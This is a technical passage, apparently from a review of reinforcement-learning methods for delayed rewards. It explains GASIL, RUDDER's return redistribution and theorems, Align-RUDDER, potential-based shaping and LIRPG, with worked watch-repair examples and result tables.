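The discriminator can change even when the policy doesn't. *Noise-conditioned Energy-based Annealed Rewards (NEAR)* (2025) describes an experiment that measured how much the rewards varied when the policy's training was paused and the discriminator's continued. The discriminator's output was unstable. The paper also warns that learning suffers when the discriminator separates the two kinds of step perfectly. Guo and colleagues found that training the discriminator too little or too much between policy updates made GASIL perform worse.

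Learning from stored data requires extra care. Kostrikov and colleagues recompute the reward with the latest discriminator every time they draw a step from the replay buffer. They also train the discriminator on steps from all past policies instead of the current one. In principle they should reweight these steps, but they found the method worked well without reweighting.

### Results with delayed rewards

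Guo and colleagues tested GASIL on simulated robots that received their rewards every 20 steps. Adding GASIL to PPO improved scores by a large margin on every task, with ten runs per task, and helped much more than it did when rewards weren't delayed. Gangwani and colleagues gave the whole reward at the end of the episode. Averaged over five runs, self-imitation scored 3,602 on Humanoid, a simulated two-legged figure, and 2,618 on Hopper, compared with 532 and 354 for PPO alone.

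Some of the gain on Hopper may come from the positive reward for staying upright. A control with a constant reward would have shown how much. Such a reward can't explain the result on HalfCheetah, where all episodes have the same length and the score rose from −1,572 to 3,686.

These results were strong in 2018, but in a later comparison by Ren and colleagues, randomized return decomposition generally did better than GASIL. They attribute GASIL's slow learning to its need for fresh data from the current policy.

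### What adding the true reward repairs

Both teams combined the discriminator's reward with the true one. In GASIL, the agent receives

r′ = r − α log(1 − D)

where r is the true reward and α sets the weight of the guidance. In the example with the safe and risky actions, the true reward favours the safe action by 3 on average. If the discriminator keeps up with the policy and α is 1, the agent takes the risky action about 5 per cent of the time and earns 4.84 on average, close to the best possible 5. With α at 3, it takes the risky action 58 per cent of the time and earns 3.25. Above 4.33, it always takes it. Guo and colleagues tried values of α from 0.02 to 1, but whether a given value is small depends on the size of the task's own rewards.

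The mixture also reduces the preference for long episodes but doesn't remove it. At D = 0.5 and α = 0.1, ten extra steps still add 0.69, which outweighs any smaller loss of true reward.

This calculation assumes that the agent can learn from the true reward, which a long delay makes difficult. Gangwani and colleagues gave the guidance a weight of ν in the policy update and the true reward a weight of 1 − ν, then varied ν. The table gives the scores when the whole reward arrives at the end of the episode.

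| Weight of the guidance (ν) | Humanoid | Hopper |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 532 | 354 |
| 0.2 | 395 | 481 |
| 0.5 | 810 | 645 |
| 0.8 | 3,602 | 2,618 |
| 1 | 3,891 | 2,633 |

The agents did well only when the true reward had little weight or none. A designer who gives the true reward enough weight to correct the guidance may therefore lose most of the benefit. Other methods that use the true reward as a correction have the same weighting problem.

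Mixing a classifier's reward with the true reward is easier when the true reward is informative but the agent can exploit it. *Generative Adversarial Post-Training Mitigates Reward Hacking in Live Human-AI Music Interaction* (2025) trains a model to play chords along with a musician, and adds a discriminator's reward to the task reward. The model can't score well on both by exploiting the task reward with unrealistic chords, or by playing realistic chords that don't suit the task. The discriminator scores each sequence as a whole, so the model doesn't earn a separate reward for every extra step. The discriminator also trains only when the average reward it gives over the last three updates is above 1, which keeps it from improving much faster than the model.

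Another option is to remove the guidance before training ends. *KiRAS* (Wei, Zhai and colleagues, 2026) teaches four-legged robots to walk, crawl and adopt other postures with a discriminator trained on the robots' best past movements. A separate penalty discourages the robots from ending episodes early. After this first phase, on flat ground, *KiRAS* switches off the discriminator's reward and trains the same policy on stairs and other rough terrain. However, the second phase also penalises the robots for departing from the actions they learned in the first, so a bad habit learned from the discriminator could persist.

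## What does RUDDER's return redistribution guarantee?

RUDDER, the method of Arjona-Medina and colleagues, divides the true return of each episode among its steps. Each episode keeps its total, so the best policies stay the same. This guarantee holds only if the steps receive the whole return, including the part that RUDDER's network fails to predict, and it doesn't ensure that the agent will find a best policy. Because RUDDER redistributes the true return instead of mixing a classifier's reward with the true reward, the designer doesn't have to decide how much weight each reward gets.

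### How the method divides a return

RUDDER trains a Long Short-Term Memory network (LSTM), which reads a sequence one step at a time and keeps a memory of earlier steps. After every step, the LSTM predicts the return of the whole episode from the steps so far. The reward for step t is the change in the prediction:

hₜ = gₜ − gₜ₋₁

Here gₜ is the prediction after step t, and the prediction before the first step counts as zero.

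The table uses invented numbers to follow one watch through the repair shop. The average return from repairing this brand is 10. A storm hits half of the parcels. The average return is 6 with a storm and 14 without one.

| Event | Prediction of the return | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| The agent repairs the watch | 10 | +10 |
| A storm delays the parcel | 6 | −4 |
| The parcel arrives | 6 | 0 |
| The buyer pays, and the return is 7 | | +1 |
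| Total | | 7 |

The agent receives the reward of 10 as soon as it repairs the watch, instead of weeks later. The loss from the storm is assigned to the step where the storm happened, so it no longer adds noise to the estimate for the repair. The last reward, 1, is the part of the return that the LSTM did not predict.

The LSTM trains on past episodes from a "lessons buffer", which favours episodes with unusual returns and those the LSTM predicted badly. In the Atari experiments, some copies of the agent also explore by choosing randomly among actions to which their policy doesn't assign too low a probability. This exploration makes the buffer more likely to contain some delayed rewards to learn from.

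### What the three theorems establish

Arjona-Medina and colleagues define a reward redistribution as a fixed procedure that spreads each episode's return, or its expected value, over the steps. They prove in Theorem 1 that redistribution does not change which policies are optimal. The probability of an episode depends on the policy and the environment, but not on the rewards. So if every episode keeps its return, each policy has the same expected return under both reward schemes, which makes the schemes return-equivalent.

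This proof does not depend on the LSTM's accuracy or on which policy produced the training data. Even an untrained network with random predictions would keep the best policies, as long as a final reward corrected the total to equal the actual return. RUDDER matches the return of every policy by construction, whereas the regression methods described earlier do so only if the return is a sum of step rewards and the data are varied enough.

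Theorem 2 concerns the delay. Let κₜ be the sum of redistributed rewards that the agent can still expect after it has received the reward for step t. A redistribution is optimal if κ is zero at every step, so that no delayed reward remains. For a given policy, and a task that pays everything at the end, this happens exactly when the expected reward for each step is

Q(sₜ,aₜ) − Q(sₜ₋₁,aₜ₋₁)

where the Q-values are those of the original task. The numbers in the table satisfy this condition. After the repair, the agent can expect −4 or +4 with equal probability, so κ is zero. In a task that ends in either success or failure, the optimal redistributed reward is the change in the probability of success.

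When κ is zero, the agent can estimate the value of a repair by averaging the immediate rewards that followed repairs, without TD learning or complete returns. Arjona-Medina and colleagues use this method in several of their experiments.

The optimal reward depends on the previous step as well as the current one. In the table, the reward for the storm is −4 because the prediction fell from 10 to 6. If a cheaper repair had led to a prediction of 7 before the storm, the same fall to 6 would have given a reward of −1. Arjona-Medina and colleagues prove that a reward based only on the current state and action cannot, in general, bring κ to zero, so they allow rewards that depend on two consecutive steps. With such rewards, the Bellman equation, which TD learning relies on, no longer holds in general.

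Theorem 3 shows why an agent can still choose its actions from the current state alone. Under an optimal redistribution, an action's Q-value is its original Q-value minus the average Q-value of the steps that led to the current state. This offset is the same for every action in that state, so the advantages do not change.

Suppose a repaired watch waits at a depot, where express delivery has a Q-value of 8 and ordinary delivery a Q-value of 6. Half of the watches there had a careful repair, with a Q-value of 10, and half had a hasty repair, with a Q-value of 7. The offset is the average of the two repair Q-values, 8.5. The average redistributed rewards are therefore −0.5 for express and −2.5 for ordinary delivery, so express is still better by 2.

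The proof assumes that the choice of delivery depends only on the state. A buffer with data from several policies can violate this assumption. If one past policy always repaired carefully and chose express, while another always repaired hastily and chose ordinary delivery, the averages become 8 − 10 = −2 for express and 6 − 7 = −1 for ordinary delivery. The agent would then choose ordinary delivery, which is the worse option. This is an estimation bias, since the total for each episode is still correct.

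### Adding back the prediction error

Without a correction, the rewards in an episode add up to the LSTM's final prediction instead of the return. If the LSTM cannot yet distinguish the brand that returns 10 from the one that returns −2, it predicts 4 for any repair, and the agent learns to repair both, as in the first section.

The appendix by Arjona-Medina and colleagues gives two ways of restoring the total. One is an extra reward immediately after the last step:

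final reward = G − (h₀ + h₁ + … + h_T)

where G is the true return. The other divides the same amount equally among all T + 1 steps, and they report using this version in experiments too. Both are residual corrections. When the extra reward comes at the end, the arithmetic is that of potential-based shaping, with the prediction as the potential and a final potential of zero.

The two versions differ in when the agent receives the correction. With a final correction, a repair of either brand earns 4 at once, and the episode ends with +6 for the profitable brand or −6 for the other. The totals are right, but the reward that distinguishes the brands is as delayed as it was originally. If the correction is instead spread evenly over a 12-step episode, the repair itself earns 4.5 or 3.5, and each later step earns 0.5 or −0.5.

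An agent that adds up all these rewards can learn to refuse the loss-making brand under either version, but one that takes the shortcut of averaging only the immediate rewards cannot, because even 3.5 is more than the 0 for refusing. Theorem 1 therefore preserves the objective but does not guarantee that the shortcut works. Arjona-Medina and colleagues write that their algorithms remain valid when the redistribution is not optimal, because the best policies are the same. But they also say that the shortcut assumes an optimal redistribution. The redistribution here is not optimal.

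Spreading the error evenly across steps works better than correcting it at the end when every step causes the same error. In the earlier regression example, polishing a watch ten times earned 50 in guidance rewards for a true return of 0. If RUDDER's LSTM made the same mistake, each polish would raise the predicted return by 5. A final correction would deduct 50 at the end, whereas an even correction would deduct 5 from every step, so each polish would earn 0 when it happened.

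The correction also brings back noise. Even a perfect prediction gives only the average return, so the difference between it and the actual return contains all the randomness that the steps do not explain. Applying the correction at the end of the episode puts this noise into the last reward, while dividing it evenly spreads the noise over the whole episode. A designer who trusted the prediction could leave the correction out, but Arjona-Medina and colleagues point out that early in training, the network's errors look the same as random rewards.

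### What the correction with κ adds

The residual correction restores the total but may leave rewards late. Arjona-Medina and colleagues propose a separate correction for this, which adds the change in κ to each reward:

corrected reward = hₜ + κₜ − κₜ₋₁

Suppose the LSTM gives +3 for repairing a watch of the loss-making brand and −5 when the packing costs appear. The total of −2 is correct, but an agent that considers only immediate rewards would make the repair. After the repair, κ is −5, so the corrected reward is 3 − 5 = −2 for the repair and −5 + 5 = 0 for the packing step.

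These additions sum to zero over the episode because κ is set to zero before the start and after the end. A wrong estimate of κ therefore cannot change the best policy. Because the additions sum to zero, they also cannot correct a wrong total, so the designer still needs the residual correction.

The agent can learn κ by TD from the rewards that remain delayed. Little remains to learn if the LSTM has already moved most of the reward to the right steps, but otherwise learning κ presumably suffers from the same slow backward transfer that RUDDER was meant to avoid. The agent can instead leave the rewards as they are and add κ to the average immediate reward to get the Q-value. The LSTM can also predict κ as an extra output, which encourages it to recognise rewards earlier.

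### Contribution analysis and explaining away

Arjona-Medina and colleagues use the term contribution analysis for any method of working out how much each step contributed to a prediction. They prefer taking differences between consecutive predictions, but they also consider integrated gradients and layer-wise relevance propagation, two general techniques for explaining a neural network's output. Because both techniques can use later steps when scoring an earlier one, the same action may receive different rewards in different episodes, which makes the rewards noisier.

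RUDDER rejects sensitivity analysis, which measures how much the prediction would change if an action changed slightly. An action can contribute a lot to a prediction even if changing it slightly would make no difference.

Explaining away, described in the section on regression, arises because the theory makes the standard requirement that the final reward depend only on the last state and action. The last state must therefore record everything relevant that happened before, so a network can ignore the rest of the episode and still predict the return perfectly.

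To prevent this, Arjona-Medina and colleagues give the LSTM the differences between consecutive states. Suppose an agent picks up a key that it will later need to open a door. Every later state shows that the agent has the key, but the difference between states shows it only at the step where the agent picks it up. The LSTM must store that event in memory to predict the return, and its prediction changes when it does so.

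RUDDER's guarantee assumes that the differences between consecutive steps are statistically independent, so that no later difference repeats information from an earlier one. This is a strong assumption. If a repaired watch starts to tick a few steps after the repair, for example, the LSTM could credit the ticking instead of the repair. In the Atari experiments, the LSTM received the current image as well as the difference between images, which gave it another way to predict from late states. An additional loss trained it to anticipate its own prediction ten steps later, to encourage it to recognise important events sooner.

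Using an LSTM also reduces false rewards. An ordinary feedforward network predicts the return separately from each state, so its errors vary from step to step, and each change in error becomes a false reward. An LSTM makes consecutive predictions from nearly the same memory, so their errors tend to be similar and cancel when one prediction is subtracted from the next.

The LSTM's return predictions can be useful before they are accurate. Arjona-Medina and colleagues first tried using an LSTM as an ordinary value function, but this failed because returns vary too much to predict well at the start of an episode. Predictions near the end are easier, and training on them taught the LSTM to store early key events. The resulting jump in the prediction was enough to guide the agent, even while the early predictions still had large errors.

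### Why the same best policy may still be hard to find

The theorems compare the best policies of two tasks and do not describe what a learning agent will do. Arjona-Medina and colleagues say that, under standard assumptions, the joint learning of LSTM and Q-values can be proved to converge. Convergence to a best policy is harder to prove, because "locally stable attractors may not correspond to optimal policies". The process can settle on a policy that is best according to the LSTM's current predictions, and training the LSTM on data from that policy then leaves those predictions unchanged.

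The optimal redistribution also depends on the agent's policy, so it changes as the agent improves. Each version of the LSTM defines a task with the same best policies, but Q-values learned under one version can be wrong under the next.

Arjona-Medina and colleagues also warn that redistribution may add "disturbing spurious reward signals". If the predicted return rises from 10 to 12 and falls back to 10 for no reason, the agent receives +2 and then −2. These rewards cancel out, but an agent that has not yet connected them will be drawn to the step that earned +2. They add that the LSTM has difficulty with very long sequences and that training it may not be worthwhile if the reward is not delayed.

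The guarantee also assumes finite episodes and a discount factor of 1, since moving rewards in time can change a discounted objective.

### The original experiments

On the task from the first section, in which only the first action matters, RUDDER needed an average of 3,520 episodes at a delay of 10 steps, 3,814 at 20 and 3,667 at 30, so the delay made almost no difference. At 30 steps, RUDDER was about 11 times as fast as Monte Carlo and 83 times as fast as Q-learning. Arjona-Medina and colleagues describe its advantage as exponential in the delay, but in these results the other methods' learning times grow much more slowly than that.

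In another task, the agent moves on a grid, and only its first two moves matter. The best pair of moves gives a reward of −50 immediately and 150 at the end, while any other pair gives 50 immediately. The table shows the average number of episodes each method needed. Look-back advice is a form of shaping whose potential depends on actions, and Q(λ) is a version of Q-learning that carries each update back over several steps.

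| Method | Delay 6 | Delay 10 | Delay 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| RUDDER (slower of two versions) | 996 | 1,186 | 1,159 |
| Look-back advice (best of three potentials) | 4,036 | 10,982 | 35,852 |
| Potential-based shaping (best of three potentials) | 11,397 | 37,033 | 170,455 |
| Q(λ) | 14,720 | 44,017 | 186,874 |

The shaping methods used potentials derived from RUDDER's own predictions, so poorer information about the task does not explain the gap. However, Arjona-Medina and colleagues left out Monte Carlo, which they say solves this task very fast. The comparison therefore shows only that RUDDER has an advantage over methods that pass information back step by step.

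In a third task, an agent had to defuse a bomb instead of collecting small rewards for running away from it. RUDDER again learned faster than Monte Carlo and Q-learning at every delay, and faster than Monte Carlo tree search, which plans by simulating possible futures.

Arjona-Medina and colleagues trained PPO with and without RUDDER on 52 Atari games, using three random seeds per game. Both versions used the same exploration strategy, with shared settings tuned for the PPO baseline. RUDDER had the higher average score during training in 32 games and the higher final score in 29. If the two versions were equally good, RUDDER would still have the higher final score in at least 29 games about a quarter of the time.

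The gains were larger in four games that Arjona-Medina and colleagues selected for their delayed rewards: Bowling, Seaquest, Venture and Solaris. In Solaris, the final score rose from 616 to 1,827. The table gives other examples, with the reasons the researchers found for the successes and failures.

| Game | PPO | PPO with RUDDER | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bowling | 56 | 192 | Credit for steering the ball |
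| Seaquest | 1,616 | 4,770 | Credit for surfacing to refill oxygen |
| Venture | 820 | 1,350 | Credit for approaching the treasure |
| Hero | 32,383 | 15,068 | Spurious rewards |
| Qbert | 28,763 | 16,631 | LSTM overfitted to the first levels |
| Breakout | 430 | 352 | Slow learning by the LSTM |
| Double Dunk | −0.3 | −5.1 | Explaining away |

These results come from a version to which Theorem 1 does not strictly apply. The agent received the changes in the prediction while the game was still running, before anyone could know the prediction error. Instead of adding the error back, Arjona-Medina and colleagues mixed the advantages calculated from the redistributed and the original rewards. The redistributed reward had a weight between 0 and 1, which they called its quality:

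quality = 1 − |G − g_T| / 2

The RUDDER experiments scaled the rewards so that the largest return seen so far was 10. An error of 2 or more therefore switched off the redistributed reward. An error of 1 gave both rewards equal weight, which leaves about half of the error, or 0.5, in the agent's objective. This is the most that can remain if the quality score reflects the agent's current episodes, so any bias in the objective should be small in a game with large differences between policies. But it is not zero, whereas a full residual correction would eliminate it.

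They also trained the LSTM on 512-step pieces instead of whole games. When a piece ended before the game did, they used PPO's value estimate for the rest of the return, so the target was partly an estimate. Splitting the games also prevented the LSTM from moving credit from one piece to an earlier one.

### Align-RUDDER: learning from a few demonstrations

RUDDER can redistribute only the rewards that the agent has found, and its LSTM needs many examples. *Align-RUDDER* (Patil, Hofmarcher and colleagues, 2020) replaces the LSTM with sequence alignment, which biologists use to find the parts of related proteins that evolution has preserved. Align-RUDDER aligns a few successful demonstrations to find the events they have in common.

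The method first groups similar changes of state into events, such as picking up a key, so that each demonstration becomes a short sequence of events. It then aligns these sequences, scoring matches of rare events higher than matches of common ones, and builds a profile that records how strongly each event belongs at each position. During training, the method scores the agent's episode so far against the profile and rewards each step in proportion to the change in that score. As in RUDDER, a final reward makes the total equal the true return.

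This final reward averages zero over the demonstrations, but not over the agent's own episodes. Suppose every demonstration uses a key and a door for a return of 10, and the agent discovers a window that leads to a return of 12. If the profile assigns no reward to using the window, the agent receives the whole 12 at the end of the episode. The agent's objective still favours the window, which it would not if a classifier's reward replaced the true one, but the guidance does not reduce the delay.

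Patil and colleagues compared alignment with the LSTM in a simple task in which the agent must collect a key and open a chest. They trained each method on 2, 5 or 10 episodes and counted an important event as detected if its reward was above the average for the episode. Alignment detected 96 per cent of these events and the LSTM 46 per cent. The test shows that alignment needs less data, but not which method would be better with thousands of episodes.

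Align-RUDDER also did better than RUDDER and several methods that learn from demonstrations on two larger grid tasks. In the video game Minecraft, where getting a diamond requires a long series of tools and materials, the agent mined a diamond, "though not frequently". It first learned to imitate the demonstrations and then trained with PPO, so the redistributed rewards were not its only guidance.

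The profile score can depend on a long history, and Patil and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot guarantee a reward that depends only on the current state and action. They extend the theory to rewards that depend on earlier history, provided the expected reward is still the difference between consecutive Q-values. They also cite a proof by Holzleitner and colleagues (2021) that RUDDER's learning methods converge under common assumptions.

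### Tests in 2026

Selvakumar returned to the watch-repair example with four brands and random transport costs. The average profit from a repair is 3.5 for two of the brands and −1.5 for the other two. The profit from a single repair is weak evidence of which pair a brand belongs to, because it has a standard deviation of about 11. Most of this variation comes from a rare transport problem that costs 7 each time it occurs.

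RUDDER averaged 3,327 episodes on this task, while Selvakumar's own method, Visual Causal-chain Bookmarking, averaged 1,532. The difference was statistically significant, with 20 runs per method. Visual Causal-chain Bookmarking tests which parts of the state change more often after one action than after the other. In every run, it found that the agent controls only whether the watch has been repaired. It then groups episodes by brand and by whether the agent repaired or refused the watch, ignoring the transport conditions, and averages the full returns in each group. This is close to Monte Carlo estimation with the irrelevant details removed. The "retrieval-weighted" credit in the paper's title belongs to a separate version for language-model agents, so this comparison does not test it.

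The new method's settings largely determine its speed. It must try both actions at least 60 times for each of the four brands, or 480 times in all, and the success measure averages over 750 episodes. These add up to 1,230, close to the 1,196 to 1,221 episodes that 19 of the 20 runs needed. The other run needed 7,757. The method also requires a small, fully observable state, whereas an LSTM can work with images.

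Selvakumar's version of RUDDER uses only the changes in the prediction and does not add back the error. The rewards therefore sum to the predicted return, and the guarantee of Theorem 1 does not apply. The omission may have had little effect on speed, because the agent estimated the value of a repair directly from the redistributed rewards, and a correction at the end of the episode would not have entered the estimate for the first decision.

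*Beyond Temporal Proximity* avoids prediction errors by dividing the actual reward among earlier events. A language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, reads what happened, picks the events that best explain the reward, and gives each a weight. Each event's share is proportional to its weight. The method can repeat this process to pass credit further back, for example from making a wooden sword to placing the table needed to make it. The shares always add up to the original reward, so a poor explanation can misplace credit but cannot change an episode's undiscounted total.

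In Crafter, a game of gathering materials and making tools, the researchers gave the whole reward at the end of the episode. With episodes of up to 1,000 steps, their method scored about twice as high as the Latent Reward method of Qu and colleagues, and PPO alone scored little higher than a random policy. They did not compare their method with RUDDER. In a test on video recommendations, they applied a discount factor of 0.95 after redistributing the reward, so the method preserved only the undiscounted total.

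## How can the true reward be used to correct other guidance rewards?

RUDDER uses the true return to correct its own predictions. A designer can similarly use it to correct guidance rewards that come from averages, regression, a classifier or a language model. Some corrections remove objective bias exactly, while others do so only if a further stage of learning succeeds.

| Correction | Is the objective bias gone? | Main cost |
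|---|---|---|
| Pay the missing part of the return at the end | Yes, exactly | The agent learns of the guidance's errors late |
| Use the learned score as a potential | Yes, exactly | A wrong score slows learning |
| Fade the guidance out | Once its weight is low enough | The agent may have stopped exploring by then |
| Train a separate policy on the guidance | Yes, for the main policy | The main policy learns from another policy's data |
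| Learn guidance that raises the true return | Only in the limit | A second learning problem on top of the first |
| Constrain the guided policy | Only if the designer knows the best true return | A second policy must learn from the delayed reward |
| Repair the guidance where it misranks episodes | Only in the limit | Comparisons between episodes |

### Paying the residual at the end

RUDDER's residual correction also works with other guidance rewards. After the last step, the agent receives an extra reward equal to the true return G minus the sum of its guidance rewards. In the task from the section on regression, the agent takes a₁ or a₂ and then a₃ or a₄, and the fitted rewards favour the wrong pair. Adding the residuals restores the correct ranking of the pairs.

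| Actions | Total guidance | Residual | Corrected total |
|---|---|---|---|
| a₁, a₃ | 0.75 | −0.75 | 0 |
| a₁, a₄ | 2.25 | +0.75 | 3 |
| a₂, a₃ | 1.25 | +0.75 | 2 |
| a₂, a₄ | 2.75 | −0.75 | 2 |

The guidance cancels out of every episode's total, so the correction works for any policy and any kind of guidance. In the example of IRCR's bias toward long episodes, the ten-step route collected 5 in guidance but had a true return of 0.5. Its residual of −4.5 brings its total down to 0.5, which is less than the return of 1 from ending the episode at once.

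The correction takes one subtraction per episode and has no settings to tune, but the agent receives it only at the end of the episode. If the agent tries the four pairs equally often, the returns have a variance of 1.19 and the residuals have a variance of 0.56, so nearly half of the variation in the return still arrives at the end.

Discounting makes the correction harder to use because, as with the bonuses described earlier, later deductions must be larger. With γ at 0.99, offsetting a guidance reward of 1 requires a deduction of 2.73 after 100 steps and about 23,000 after 1,000 steps.

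### Using the learned score as a potential

The other exact correction is potential-based shaping that uses a learned score of states as the potential. The score can come from a model that is often wrong, because the shaping proof does not require an accurate potential. However, the potential must be zero wherever an episode ends.

Müller and Kudenko tested their image-comparison method with small vision language models. On seven simulated robot-arm tasks, the models chose the image closer to the goal between 48 and 75 per cent of the time, while always choosing the first image would have been right 49.5 per cent of the time. On five of these tasks, they compared their potential-based method with adding the same kind of score directly to the true reward. Adding the score directly interfered with learning on three tasks, while their method sped up learning on all five.

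They also replaced the model with a simulated judge of fixed accuracy, using 20 runs at each accuracy level. Even when every judgement was wrong, the agents learned to open a door. They started more slowly than agents without shaping but later overtook them, perhaps because the misleading potential made them explore more. Shaping clearly helped once accuracy reached 60 per cent. In tasks where the goal pays 1, Müller and Kudenko kept the potential below 0.9 so that the step into the goal still brings a positive net reward when the agent loses the potential.

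In *Robo-Dopamine*, Tan, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a model on about 3,400 hours of video to estimate a robot's progress on a task, from 0 to 1. They do not use the plain change in progress as the reward, because leaving γ out of the shaping formula would reward the robot for staying in a promising state, as in an earlier example. Suppose the robot holds a peg just above a hole, at a progress of 0.9. Under the plain reward, staying there forever is worth 0.9. If an attempt to insert the peg succeeds 80 per cent of the time and otherwise permanently loses all progress, it is worth about 0.8, so the robot would not try.

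On three real-world tasks, robots succeeded 85.0 per cent of the time with the potential-based reward and 41.3 per cent without it. Tan and colleagues report that the robots without it stopped in states that were good enough.

However, the "true" reward in their system also comes from the progress model. The robot receives a reward of 1 when its estimated progress reaches 0.95. In a separate test, the model correctly classified the outcomes of 92.8 per cent of 180 recorded attempts. Shaping preserves the best policy under this automated reward, even if that policy exploits the model's mistakes about success.

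In *Policy-Invariant Reward Shaping from LLM Feedback*, Hounwanou, Eze and Gaba (2026) use a language model to score progress towards a subgoal, such as opening a door. They checked the theory in a three-state task where the best policy has a return of 0.9. The best policy stayed the same under all four potentials, including one with values 10 to 20 times the size of the task's rewards.

The check is less reassuring than it looks, because the final state could keep its potential. In the test with a potential of 1 everywhere, this made the shaped return 0.71 instead of −0.1. If the final state had a potential of −5 and the others had 0, the return from finishing would be 0.9 − 0.81 × 5 = −3.15. Never finishing would lose 0.1 per step, for a discounted total of −1, so the agent would prefer not to finish. The language model's scores cannot be negative, but unequal positive scores can cause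 the same problem, as in the earlier examples with two endings.

When the subgoal changes, a state's potential can again change between the agent's arrival and its departure. The formula that Hounwanou and colleagues use scores both states of a step against the old subgoal. Suppose an open door scores 1 for the subgoal "open the door" and 0.2 for the next subgoal. The agent is credited with 1 when it arrives but loses only 0.2 when it leaves, so it keeps about 0.8 for passing through. Their three-state check does not test this case.

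### Why an exact correction can bring back the delay

The corrected rewards over a whole episode always add up to the true return G, whatever the guidance. If an agent learns by Monte Carlo estimation, its estimate for the first action is therefore exactly the same as it would be without guidance, including the noise. For later actions, the correction only subtracts the guidance that the agent has already received.

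Guidance can help an agent that learns by TD, because the agent reacts to early rewards before it knows the return. But TD must still pass the residual, the part that the guidance got wrong, back through the episode, as it did with the original reward. An exact correction is therefore fast only when the guidance needs little correction. In the two-step task, the fitted rewards favour a₂ over a₁ by 0.5 as soon as the agent acts. If a₄ follows, the residuals favour a₁ by 1.5. If the residual arrives 50 steps later, the agent learns the misleading preference quickly but corrects it slowly.

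Potentials have the same limitation. In *Behavior Alignment via Reward Function Optimization*, Gupta, Chandak and colleagues (2023) prove that a potential does not change the average update of a basic policy-gradient method, which adjusts the policy to raise its return. But it can make the updates noisier.

For example, suppose an agent chooses equally often between two actions, which return 10 and 8, and a single parameter controls its preference for the first. Its updates to this parameter are +5 and −4, which average 0.5. Subtracting a potential of 9 makes both updates exactly 0.5, so the noise disappears. Subtracting a potential of −20 makes the updates +15 and −14, which still average 0.5, but the agent needs far more data to detect that average.

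### Fading the guidance out

A designer can avoid the late correction by adding the guidance r̂ to the true reward r with a weight w and reducing w during training:

r′ = r + w r̂

In the two-step task, a₁ followed by a₄ is then worth 3 + 2.25w, and a₂ followed by a₄ is worth 2 + 2.75w. The policy with the highest total is the correct one whenever w is below 2, so the bias disappears before w reaches zero. If the better of two policies led by only 0.01 in true return and the guidance favored the other by 1, w would have to fall below 0.01. A designer rarely knows these differences, which is a reason to reduce w to zero.

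Once the weight on the guidance reward reaches zero, the objective is exact, but the agent's behavior may not reflect it. If the agent has almost stopped trying a₁ by then, it collects little new data that could change its policy. It also has to learn the remaining difference from the delayed reward alone. The guidance must therefore fade slowly enough for the agent to find the true reward, but end early enough to leave time for correcting mistaken behavior.

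### Letting another policy provide the guidance

In *Action Guidance*, Huang and Ontañón (2020) train an auxiliary policy on the shaped reward and the main policy only on the true reward. The auxiliary policy chooses 95 per cent of the actions at first, and its share then falls steadily to zero. Both policies learn from the same episodes throughout. The two-learner method of Cipollone and colleagues, described earlier, separates the objectives similarly.

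The main policy's objective is never biased, but its data come mostly from another policy. An unbiased update would weight each episode by how likely the main policy was to produce it relative to the other policy, which is the product of the probability ratios at every step. If the main policy is 0.9 times as likely to take each of 100 actions, the weight is about 0.00003, so a few episodes with much larger weights would dominate the update. Huang and Ontañón instead use a separate ratio for each step and limit its effect, as PPO does. This reduces the noise but leaves an estimation error until the main policy chooses its own actions.

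They tested the method in a simple strategy game. In one task, the true reward is 1 for each combat unit the agent produces. In the other, it is 1 for winning the match and −1 for losing. The short schedule keeps guidance heavy for 800,000 steps, then fades it over 1 million steps. The long schedule uses 2 million and 7 million steps. The table gives averages over ten runs.

| Training | Combat units produced | Match result |
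|---|---|---|
| True reward only | 0.00 | −0.07 |
| Shaped reward only | 9.57 | 0.08 |
| Action guidance, short schedule | 9.48 | −0.05 |
| Action guidance, long schedule | 6.96 | 0.52 |

These versions of action guidance also skip updates on data without true reward. Without this rule, the short schedule produced only 2.95 units and the long one scored 0.11 in matches. The rule did not always help, since the long schedule produced 8.31 units without it. The match result of 0.52 varied a lot between runs, with a reported spread of 0.35.

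The policies behaved differently even when their scores were similar. Agents trained on the shaped reward gathered all the resources before producing any combat units, because gathering also earned a reward. Agents guided on the short schedule did both at once. In one pair of examples, the guided agent had three units by time 890, while the shaped-reward agent had three by time 1,410. Agents guided on the long schedule also gathered everything first. Longer guidance made the true reward easier to find in the harder task, but it also made the main policy behave more like the auxiliary policy.

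### Learning guidance from its effect on the true return

In *Optimal Rewards in Multiagent Teams*, Liu, Singh and colleagues distinguish between using a reward to evaluate behaviour and using one to guide the agent while it learns or plans. An agent with limited data or computing power may earn more true reward when a different reward guides it. On this view, the designer should judge a guidance reward by the true return of the agent it produces, even if the best policy under the guidance reward is not the best under the true reward.

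Zheng, Oh and Singh (2018), in *On Learning Intrinsic Rewards for Policy Gradient Methods*, turned this idea into LIRPG, one of the methods in the earlier comparison with IRCR. LIRPG learns the policy's parameters θ and the guidance's parameters η in alternate updates:

θ′ = θ + α × gradient of (true return + λ × guidance return)

η′ = η + β × gradient of the true return of policy θ′

The first update follows both rewards. The second asks how a small change in the guidance would have changed the new policy, and how that change in the policy would have affected the true return. Multiplying the two gives the meta-gradient:

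∇η J(θ′) = ∇θ′ J(θ′) × ∇η θ′

where J is the true return.

Suppose that in the watch-repair shop, repairing a watch of the loss-making brand has a true reward of −2, refusing it has a true reward of 0, and the guidance adds 4 for a repair. The agent repairs half of these watches, and a single parameter controls its preference for repairing. With α and λ at 1, the first update raises the probability of a repair to 62 per cent. A small increase in the guidance would raise the policy's parameter by 0.25 times as much, and raising that parameter lowers the true return at a rate of 0.47. The meta-gradient is therefore about −0.12, and with β at 1, the guidance falls from 4 to 3.88. Once repeated updates bring the guidance below 2, the true loss outweighs it.

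The correction can stall if the policy settles too soon. When the agent already repairs 99 per cent of these watches, the meta-gradient is about 600 times smaller than before. Each update to the guidance also needs an estimate of the true return, so the guidance, rather than the policy, now has to be learned from the delayed reward. This can still help, because guidance learned in some episodes can give the policy immediate feedback in others.

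Zheng and colleagues delayed the rewards by 20 steps in five simulated robot tasks and trained PPO with and without LIRPG, with ten runs each. Adding LIRPG improved performance on four tasks and reduced it on Ant. Training the policy on the learned reward alone worked about as well as using both rewards on three tasks, worse on Hopper and better on HalfCheetah. The learned reward therefore contained much of the information needed to train the policy.

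LIRPG also beat its baseline on all 15 Atari games the researchers tried, by more than 10 per cent on nine. But they tried up to 24 combinations of two settings for LIRPG and reported the best results, while the baseline kept its default settings. The robot results are better evidence because the researchers did not tune LIRPG separately for each task.

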